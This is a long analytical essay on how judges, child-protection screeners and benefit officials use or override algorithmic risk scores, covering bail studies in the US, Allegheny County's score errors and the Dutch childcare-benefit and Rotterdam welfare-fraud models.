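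The method depends on extending the line correctly. As a check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the few remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of the judges still did worse than the score, compared with 90 percent in the main analysis. The method also assumes that judges are trying to minimise misconduct. This is reasonable here because the city's law forbids them to pursue any other goal when deciding on release.

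### How the overrides turned out

The study covered 37,855 cases. Each defendant received two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16 percent received a 6 for new arrest, which led the system to recommend detention. Judges released 54 percent of those defendants, and detained 12 percent of the people the system recommended releasing.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates, an increase of 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the score, and 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than a lottery, but this figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about two-fifths to nearly all. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 percent figures in the abstract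 of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025), where they describe most judges' override decisions as "no better than random". The 2.4-point and 69 percent figures come from their working paper.

Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who did one point worse than the score in the first half did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

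Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everybody, compared with 13.8 percent of those the system recommended releasing. Following the recommendations would therefore lower the misconduct rate by less than a percentage point compared with releasing the same number of defendants at random. A court that releases most people has little room to improve on that. The judges did worse than random release, since 15.9 percent of the people they released committed misconduct. They seem to have detained people who were safer than average. A more sophisticated machine-learning formula would have cut the rate by a further 0.4 points, and 95 percent of judges did worse than that formula.

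The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that gave the scores, the criminal record, the charges and a few personal details. The hearing took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. The judge typically asked the defendant nothing, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little. Because the judges' extra context was only a few lines in a file, the study provides little evidence about reviewers who phone to find out more, as Irene's caseworker did.

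### What the better judges used

Individual judges' results were too noisy to identify the top 10 percent with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared two broader groups. They put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the score, and everyone else in the stronger group. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the stronger ones lowered it by 1.5. The stronger group probably includes some judges who would prove worse than the score if more of their decisions were available, which should, if anything, make the difference between the groups look smaller.

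Years of experience, gender, race, party and having a law degree did not predict which judges were stronger. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers found no clear overall explanation for why some judges did better. Stronger and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often, at the same levels of risk, and for people with similar records.

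The gap between the stronger and weaker judges seems to come from how they used facts that the score left out. To test this, the researchers built formulas that imitated each group's release decisions using only the recorded facts. The two formulas performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score. The stronger judges did better than their formula, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So both groups treated the recorded facts in much the same way, but the stronger judges drew useful information from the other facts, while the weaker judges mostly added noise.

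Some of that noise came from information in the report. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

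Events outside the case also added noise to judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The next defendants had no connection to that person, and a different judge had usually granted the earlier release, but release rates still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal by the end of them. The whole effect came from the weaker judges. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra detentions do not appear to have singled out risky defendants.

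The researchers also asked judges what they considered when setting money bail, and 28 replied. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race. So few replies would be weak evidence alone, but the court records are consistent with them. At the same risk score, weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Stronger judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment, supervision or staying away from the victim.

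These conditions can improve a judge's results even if she predicts no better than anyone else. If she sends a defendant for drug treatment and it works, the misconduct rate among her defendants falls. The stronger judges may therefore have done better partly by reducing defendants' risk. The system recommended only release, release with check-ins, or detention, and a better set of options might have achieved some of the same benefit without any overrides.

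### Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County

The city's judges could be compared with a score they had used for years. Other researchers have studied what happens when a court first introduces a score or a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia as case studies and argued that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. Its 2011 version had twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and most other answers added 1 or 2. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high risk. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate, but judges granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of those. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

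Megan Stevenson was the first to study this law, in 2018, and she examined its changes as a package. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) isolates the effect of one change, the recommendation. The risk calculation stayed the same when the recommendation was introduced, and people just above the high-risk cut-off received no recommendation, so Albright could compare decisions on either side of the cut-off before and after June 2011. The law also told judges to consider the risk level, which they had already been doing in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

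The judges changed their decisions without learning much new about the defendants. Albright's clearest example is people charged with misdemeanours who had no past convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could see they were low-risk, yet judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to grant them lenient bail.

Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because part of the blame now goes to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. This protection is valuable because, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient, since nobody can observe that a detained person would have come to court. A judge who wants to avoid public mistakes therefore has a reason to detain too many people, whatever she believes about their risk. The evidence on bail decisions fits this account well but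 doesn't show what the judges were thinking.

Virginia used a score at sentencing to identify people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations. As a result, there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. These departures are harder to call mistakes than those of bail judges, because a sentence may also have to reflect how much punishment a crime deserves. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly. But the simulation relies on the assumption that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate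 as released people with the same score, which Angelova and colleagues took care to avoid.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors, mainly a defendant's record of convictions and missed court dates, plus age. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the score only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge released 74.4 percent of defendants on a signature, without cash bail, when the score was available, and 74.8 percent when it was not. About 29 to 30 percent of defendants in each group missed court.

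A trial of this size could easily miss a difference of three or four points, which is larger than the average harm from overrides in the study by Angelova and colleagues. The trial therefore cannot rule out effects that would matter, though it does make a dramatic improvement unlikely. In later analyses, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time and made no fewer errors with the score than without it.

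One of those analyses also found that the recommendations alone produced more false positives than the judges' own decisions. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding because the two studies make different comparisons. The Dane County researchers tested the recommendations with their existing cut-offs, while Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only the ranking. A score can rank defendants better than judges do even if its cut-off would send too many of them to jail. Imai and colleagues had already warned that the recommendations might be too severe unless one considers a new crime much worse than an unnecessary detention.

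Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded in a March 2026 review that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, and in Virginia the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. High override rates are evidence against blind obedience, but weaker evidence about how carefully judges check the recommendations they accept.

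### Race and the direction of overrides

Judges' overrides can treat two groups differently even if the score treats them alike. In New York City, judges departed from the tool's recommendations more often for Black and Hispanic defendants, according to a Data Collaborative for Justice study reported by the news site Hell Gate. In cases with violent felony charges where the tool recommended release, judges set bail for Black defendants at a rate 51 percent higher than for white defendants.

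A gap like this does not show how many of the overrides were mistaken, since the judges may have had information that the tool did not use. Finding out requires estimating how the detained people in each group would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) does this for New York, using the near-random assignment of judges to estimate average risk by race. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the decisions themselves, leaving about a third for differences in risk. However, the study examines release decisions in general, not departures from a score.

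Angelova and colleagues apply a similar correction to overrides. For about a third of their judges, the gap between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than it was under the score. The judges who improved accuracy also tended to improve fairness, so a court may not have to choose between the two. Judges' reaction to an unrelated violent crime widened the gap, as release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. In Virginia, race also predicted departures from the recommendation, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

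### Should the court stop allowing overrides?

Angelova and colleagues conclude that their city could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. The evidence on ranking is good, but saying that the court should follow the recommendations automatically is a much bigger step. Somebody would then have to choose a threshold, whereas the study fixes it by comparing each judge with the score at her own release rate.

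The choice of release threshold could matter more than how defendants are ranked by risk. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million, if release rates stayed the same. A few days in jail can lead people to lose their jobs and make them more likely to plead guilty. Releasing everybody would free about 1,950 more people a year and be worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. They describe this as a way to lower the misconduct rate, and the rate would fall from 15.9 to 14.7 percent of those released. But the number of incidents would rise by about 170 a year, by rough arithmetic from their figures, because more people would be free to commit them. At the study's estimate of some $9,000 each, these would cost about $1.5 million, and even at ten times that estimate they would cost far less than $58 million.

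These estimates of the cost of crime are deliberately low and open to dispute, but they show that the gain from better ranking is small compared with what is at stake in deciding how many people to detain.

Full automation would mean detaining everyone with the top score for new arrests. The estimated misconduct rates of 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those recommended for release imply a rate of about 20 percent for this top-scoring group. Among those the judges released against the recommendation, the rate was closer to 29 percent. Daniel's court detains at 25 percent, so it would release the group if it relied on the first figure and detain it if it relied on the second.

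Both figures can be right only if the high-scoring people whom judges detained were much safer than those they released. Bad overrides would produce that pattern, but so would a small extrapolation error. If the estimate for all defendants is one point too low, the implied rate for the high-scoring group is more than six points too low. The study's evidence that most judges rank defendants badly is therefore much stronger than any evidence it offers about whether this group should be in jail.

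Misconduct is also a proxy, because an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. A score could therefore predict arrests better than judges do without predicting crime any better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which do not depend on police resources. Angelova and colleagues reran their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results each time. This makes it unlikely that police behaviour explains the judges' poor performance. But a missed court date does not always mean that someone fled, since many people in New York did not know when to appear.

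The city in this comparison had also updated its tool several times to reflect recent defendants. An outdated score may not outperform judges by as much.

Banning overrides would also stop good judges from improving on the score. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the court could instead add to the formula the facts those judges use, and give all judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. The first proposal would let every defendant benefit from what the best judges notice. Under the second, judges would learn about releases that went wrong but not about needless detentions, so they may become stricter.

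*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some power to override: the data can contain errors, and unusual facts can make the score unreliable in a particular case. The 2.4-point figure is an average over every departure from the ranking, so it does not show how judges did when the score itself was wrong. Correcting a miscalculated score, as child-protection staff have done, is a different task from overruling a sound one. A court could let judges correct such errors freely but require a judge who overrides for any other reason to name a fact that the score left out.

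## Child-protection staff and wrongly calculated scores

In August 2016 the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began to use a risk score. A software fault made many of the scores wrong, and the county only discovered it later. Most of the bail judges in the last section did worse than a score that was working as designed. The Allegheny fault makes it possible to test whether reviewers go along with scores that are wrong.

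### The hotline and the score

The hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The callers are mostly social agencies, relatives, schools, police, doctors and therapists, and about one in eight is anonymous. State law requires an investigation whenever the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse. The other calls mainly concern neglect. They made up 85 percent of the referrals analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). A call screener recommends whether to send an investigator for these calls, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

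The screener knows what the caller alleges and how old the children are. She can also look up everyone in the household in a county database of earlier child-protection cases, arrests and contact with other public services. A search can return hundreds of entries. Before 2016 the county gave screeners little guidance on how to weigh them, and it could not tell whether a screener had looked at them.

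The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses past records to produce a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version, which predicted whether the county would place each child outside the home and whether somebody would call the hotline about the child again. Its developers fitted it to referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, using child-protection, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health records for everyone connected with the referral. The screener saw a single score, the highest across both predictions and all the children. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the system labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener could decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

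The county has revised the tool several times. In 2026, Rittenhouse and her co-authors, two of whom built the tool under contract to the county, still wrote about it in the present tense and named the July 2019 version as the latest. That version predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years, and it does not use race. For most families with scores above 17, the screener now sees a high-risk notice with no number, and the family is investigated unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. Some low-scoring families without young children get a notice that recommends no investigation, which the screener can override without a supervisor's agreement.

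### What a removal measures

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but it trains the tool on what agencies and courts did later. A removal is therefore a proxy outcome. Before one can happen, somebody has to notice the harm and call, and then an investigator and a court have to act. If courts removed only children who had really come to harm,

P(removal) = P(harm) × P(call | harm) × P(removal | call and harm).

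Owen is an invented seven-year-old whose mother receives drug treatment and benefits through the county. His classmate's mother has the same problem but pays for private treatment. Each boy has a 10 percent chance of serious harm, and half of all reports of real harm lead to removal. Owen's family sees nurses and caseworkers every week, so the chance that someone would report the harm is 80 percent, compared with 40 percent for his classmate. Owen's chance of removal is therefore 4 percent and his classmate's is 2 percent. A tool that estimates the chance of removal accurately will rate Owen's risk as twice his classmate's, even though both boys are equally likely to be seriously harmed.

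A second call to the hotline is an even weaker proxy, since an angry neighbour can make one when nothing has happened.

The same imbalance affects the information that goes into the score. The county's database records Owen's mother's treatment but not the other mother's. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that relying on such a tool could disadvantage families who have asked the government for help. An investigation also adds entries to the file, which can raise the family's next score. A screener can correct some of this. If she reads that Owen's mother sought treatment herself and completed it, she can give that entry less weight. But she can't fill in what is missing from the classmate's file.

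Hospital records can help test how badly the proxy misleads, because they don't depend on what a child-protection agency decides. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Its developers had trained it on removals, yet children with higher scores also had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. The pattern held across the main racial, gender and income groups. So removals carry information about harm, at least in Colorado, although this does not establish that families in equal danger get equal scores.

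### The false zeros

The Allegheny tool miscalculated scores because some of the database queries that supplied it with facts about each family returned zero instead of a count or a "yes". Suppose Owen's older sister once spent a year in foster care. If the query returns no earlier placements, the screen might show 13 when the correct score is 18, and the mandatory label would not appear. The screener can still open the file and read about the sister.

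De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores. They left out referrals that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned a family already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals. Families with the same displayed score had different chances of an investigation depending on whether that score was correct, so screeners were not following the tool blindly.

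| What the screen displayed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, when it was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory label, all referrals | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |

Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the size of the error hardly affected how often screeners chose an investigation. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to choose one as when the label appeared. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated families with these scores less often than others with the same displayed score, but only in the top band.

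The investigations mostly supported the screeners' choices. Among investigated referrals shown with a score of 11 to 15, the county offered the family services in more than half of those whose correct score was higher, and in 15 percent of the rest. Investigators work in separate offices and do not see the score, so they were not deferring to it. But they may have read the same family history as the screener, and a long history could have influenced both.

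### What the later study qualifies

The researchers studied the fault again in a longer paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a slightly different sample and a regression that controlled for the allegation, the month and the individual screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families whose scores were too low as for other families with the same correct score, although a screener who recognised the error should have treated the two groups alike. Once investigated, the underestimated families also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

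The likely reason is that the fault did not affect cases at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case, so the affected families may have been at greater risk than even their correct scores indicated. Screeners could have been responding to that extra risk, perhaps because of what the caller told them. The comparison is still good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but much weaker evidence of how much of the error they corrected.

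The result for families who got the mandatory label by mistake also looks less reassuring when they are compared with similar families who had no label, as Fogliato and colleagues did. The 57 percent in the table is lower than the rate for labelled families in general, which suggests some resistance to the label, but the mislabelled families were still more likely to be investigated than the unlabelled ones. Their investigations also led less often to services or a reopened case. This looks like automation bias, and the requirement for a supervisor's approval may have contributed. But the later sample had only 41 such referrals, and the difference in investigation rates was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

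There is also a difficulty with the "correct" scores, because the two papers give conflicting pictures of the fault. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it as affecting a small fraction of referrals, but the counts in the later paper imply that the displayed score exactly matched the recalculated one for only 22 percent. It was too low for 53 percent and too high for 25 percent, usually by a little. Of 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, 1,958 appeared without it.

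Some of these mismatches arose because the records had changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores, not because of the false zeros. For instance, the county might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation can lead to such a change, so a few families may look like underestimates that a screener spotted when in fact the investigation raised their recalculated scores. The researchers think these changes had little effect on the scores, and they are probably right, but they could not reproduce the fault to check.

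### Did the screeners simply distrust the tool?

General distrust of the tool does not fit the change in screeners' decisions after its launch. If all screeners had ignored every score, they would also have seemed to override the wrong ones, but their decisions would have stayed the same. In the later sample, the share of referrals they investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, and fell from 61 to 49 percent among everyone else. No similar shift occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the launch.

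Screeners may also have made up their own minds and given the score only a little weight, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Families who should have had the label faced investigation at about the same rate whether or not it appeared on the screen, so the label cannot account for the whole increase. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, and suggest that the tool's arrival may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. Someone who reads the history and listens to the caller will often reach the right decision despite a wrong score, without suspecting that the score is wrong.

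De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, which implies that staff had not detected it. Staff seem to have compensated for it one family at a time, and the broken queries remained for the county to find. The researchers also see a danger in displaying those facts, because staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. The false zeros would then have misled them too.

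The most convincing explanation for the screeners' success is their access to the original records. Anyone can check a past foster placement, like Meehl's broken leg, and noticing that the score omits it takes no skill at forecasting. There is little reason to think the screeners had such skill. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they almost never learned what happened to the families they had referred or turned away, so they had little chance to improve with practice. The bail judges, by contrast, were trying to predict better than a sound score.

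Many of the Allegheny screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Nobody can answer that from data that end in December 2017. The question matters more as the staff who worked without a score leave.

### A trial with the score switched on and off

The fault shows how staff coped with wrong scores, but not whether children are safer when staff have correct ones. Grimon and Mills tested this in Colorado with a randomised trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could see a score for each child. They did not have to consult it, and it came with no recommendation. The teams' notes record the score in at least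 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

The Colorado score left out the current allegation, so teams could not sensibly base a decision on the score alone. A child with no history of contact would score low, but state law would still require an investigation if the caller described sexual abuse. A child with a long history might score 20 even if the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The scale was also easy to misread, because a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. The teams could see these percentages but appear to have discussed only the score.

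Children whose teams could see the score later had 29 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, an average of 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. These teams chose different families to investigate but did not investigate more overall. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those whom teams without the score turned away. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which makes it unlikely that injury admissions fell because parents were avoiding hospitals.

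The size of the benefit is uncertain because, given the reported standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 51 percent. After registering their plan, Grimon and Mills also decided to focus on children referred in the first year, though they report that the main results hold for the full sample.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped by freeing the teams to think about what it did not cover. Teams that saw the score, which summarised the family's past, wrote more about the new allegation and about which adult had custody. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring child would probably not have helped, because the teams were already good at identifying the high-scoring children who would come to little harm. Grimon and Mills also estimated how well the score could have done with no people involved.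 Even their most favourable estimate was no better than the results of the teams with the score, though the comparison is imprecise.

A second trial, in Northampton County, tested supervisors more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records ordered more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and that these children's families had fewer later referrals for maltreatment.

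### Discretion and race

About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the referrals to its child-protection system involve a Black child. Fogliato and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the result of choosing the same number of families by the tool's displayed scores alone, highest first.

| Who decides | Investigated, referrals with a Black child | Investigated, other referrals | Gap |
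|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Staff decisions also narrowed the gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 65 percent of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 54 percent of the rest. When staff made the decisions, the rates were 58 and 57 percent. The gaps were smaller because screeners also considered things that the score left out. They did not follow the score more closely for one group than for another.

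Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues that also compared decisions made with the tool to what the tool would do without human input. They object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without staff. The same objection applies to the last row of the table. The simulation is still useful to anyone considering full automation, but it cannot show whether the tool improved on what the county did before.

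The two papers disagree on whether the gap between Black and white families narrowed after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed nearly 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap in investigations, initially 10.9 percentage points, fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their longer study period does not explain why Fogliato and colleagues found no change, because the gap in investigations fell most sharply soon after the launch and later widened again. The papers do select referrals differently, with staff investigating about 60 percent of them in one sample and 44 percent in the other. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

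Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the improvement among families with the highest scores, for whom investigation is the default. The racial gap among these families fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and the reduction lasted. Differences between screeners also shrank, and the default seems to have restrained the screeners who had treated Black and white families most differently. So limiting screeners' discretion may have narrowed the racial gap among the highest-scoring families, even though discretion in the same county kept the overall gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it.

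In the Colorado trial, teams with the score were more likely to stop investigating low-scoring children if the children were Black, with no measurable rise in harm. But this evidence is weak because Black children were only 3.6 percent of the sample, about 170 children. The Northampton trial found no sign that the score widened racial disparities. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) contrasts the courts with child protection, where overrides may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

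A smaller gap is an improvement only if investigations are better targeted at the children who need them. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself raises the risk of maltreatment, so equal investigation rates for rich and poor neighbourhoods could mean that screeners are missing children in the poor ones. They tried to allow for this by comparing Black and white children with the same potential for later maltreatment, measured by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months. The gap still narrowed, from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They acknowledge that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens. If courts remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger, some of the remaining gap will look justified when it is not.

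## Welfare-fraud scores built on earlier investigations

The call screeners in Allegheny County saw a score and could open the records behind it, which is probably why they coped as well as they did when the score was wrong. Between 2013 and 2019, a risk model chose childcare benefit claims for Dutch officials to check, but these officials saw neither the score nor the reason for it. Developers also fitted this model, like a welfare-fraud score in Rotterdam, largely to cases that officials had already picked out for checking. This is a weakness because such cases reflect where an agency has looked for mistakes as well as where the mistakes are.

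### The childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so a family can end up owing money. In April 2013 the authority began using a model to decide which new claims and changes an official should check before payment. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance, describes the model. Staff gave the software thousands of claims that officials had found to be correct or incorrect, and it calculated how well each indicator separated the two groups. The indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent was single, and the distance from home to the nursery. Every month the model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than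 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

The target outcome was an incorrect claim, whether the parent had cheated or misread the form.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, and people with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry gives two reasons for including this indicator. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and then collected benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes, though this seems a better reason to improve the form than to raise their scores.

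Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because a foreign applicant must be living in the country lawfully. But the model used citizenship and had no indicator for lawful residence, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The report concluded that the tax authority could have managed with less intrusive data and that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory. The regulator later imposed a fine of €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data, the trade publication Computable reported.

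Removing that indicator would not have made the high scores representative. In one analysis of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims, the ministry found that parents were overrepresented if they lived in cities, had no partner, had a family income below €20,000, used many hours of care or did not have Dutch nationality. It attributes part of this to the benefit itself, because parents on low incomes receive the most, but accepts that it cannot rule out bias. Staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield over the years, but did not look properly at whom it selected until late 2019.

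### Review without reasons

Officials checked these claims against the legal requirements and asked the parents for documents if something looked wrong. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the officials did not know why the system had selected a case.

Hiding the score from reviewers has some merit, because a reviewer who sees 0.9 at the top of a file may look for reasons to agree with it, a form of automation bias. Hiding the reason for the score is harder to defend. In an invented example, a parent called Leila uses a nursery 40 kilometres from home because it is next to the hospital where she works, and the distance raises her score. A reviewer who knew this could phone her and settle the matter in a minute. Without that information, he can't dismiss the suspicion, so he checks everything and finds that she has underpaid her own share of the nursery fees by €150.

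Leila's claim now counts as incorrect, although the distance to the nursery had nothing to do with the mistake. The tax authority also trained its model on the claims the model had selected, so her file would become more evidence that a distant nursery predicts an incorrect claim.

Parents knew even less. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that those who asked which information was false or missing often got no answer. Some parents later managed to see their files, but the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, says the files did not show what had prompted the checks. A court might not find out either, because it mainly examines the written grounds for the decision and may never consider how the case was selected.

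Selection harmed parents before officials reached a conclusion. New applicants could wait several months for their first payment. Amnesty International says selection led to the suspension of benefits, whereas the Dutch Ministry of Finance says existing payments continued and only requested increases were delayed. The ministry also admits that officials wrongly reduced benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly.

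The planned replacement would select claims using fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the tenant does not know which figure to enter. Reviewers, who were given no reason under the old system, would know which sign had led to the selection and would tell the applicant. In September 2021 the benefits office decided to try this on 500 claims for housing benefit.

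### What the model did and what the law did

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International, in its report on the machine learning model used to look for fraud, calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. An article by WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, correctly says that the accusations came "after a machine learning system was used to try to spot wrongdoing", but this wording makes the model sound like the main cause.

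The model affected who got checked, while the law and the recovery rules affected what a mistake cost. A parent's expected loss is roughly

P(check) × P(mistake found | check) × cost of the mistake.

Suppose the model raises Leila's chance of a check from 2 to 10 percent, and she has received €9,000 in benefits. If she had to pay only the €150, the model would raise her expected loss from €3 to €15. But the rules at the time let the tax authority reclaim the whole €9,000, which made the expected loss 60 times larger. A fair lottery for checks would have made Leila less likely to lose the money, but the parents it picked would have lost just as much.

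According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the tax authority to take back everything it had paid. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. The authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was sound.

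Staff at the Dutch social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, according to *Unprecedented injustice*, the House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report. The highest administrative court supported the strict reading of the rules for years and apologised only in 2021, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

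Officials also chose people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. However, these investigations were not clearly separate from the model. In 2022 members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked why the government had denied that investigators of organised fraud used the model's scores when they had. The government replied that the earlier state secretary had not known, and promised an outside inquiry into how widely officials had used the scores.

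### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 the city used a model to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules, and it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some only had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out how many people lived there.

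*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. Journalists rarely get such access, but the city gave them the model, its code and, by accident, most of the training data. The model has 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, some 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions of the person, down to comments on physical appearance. It combines 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions about these inputs and corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it.

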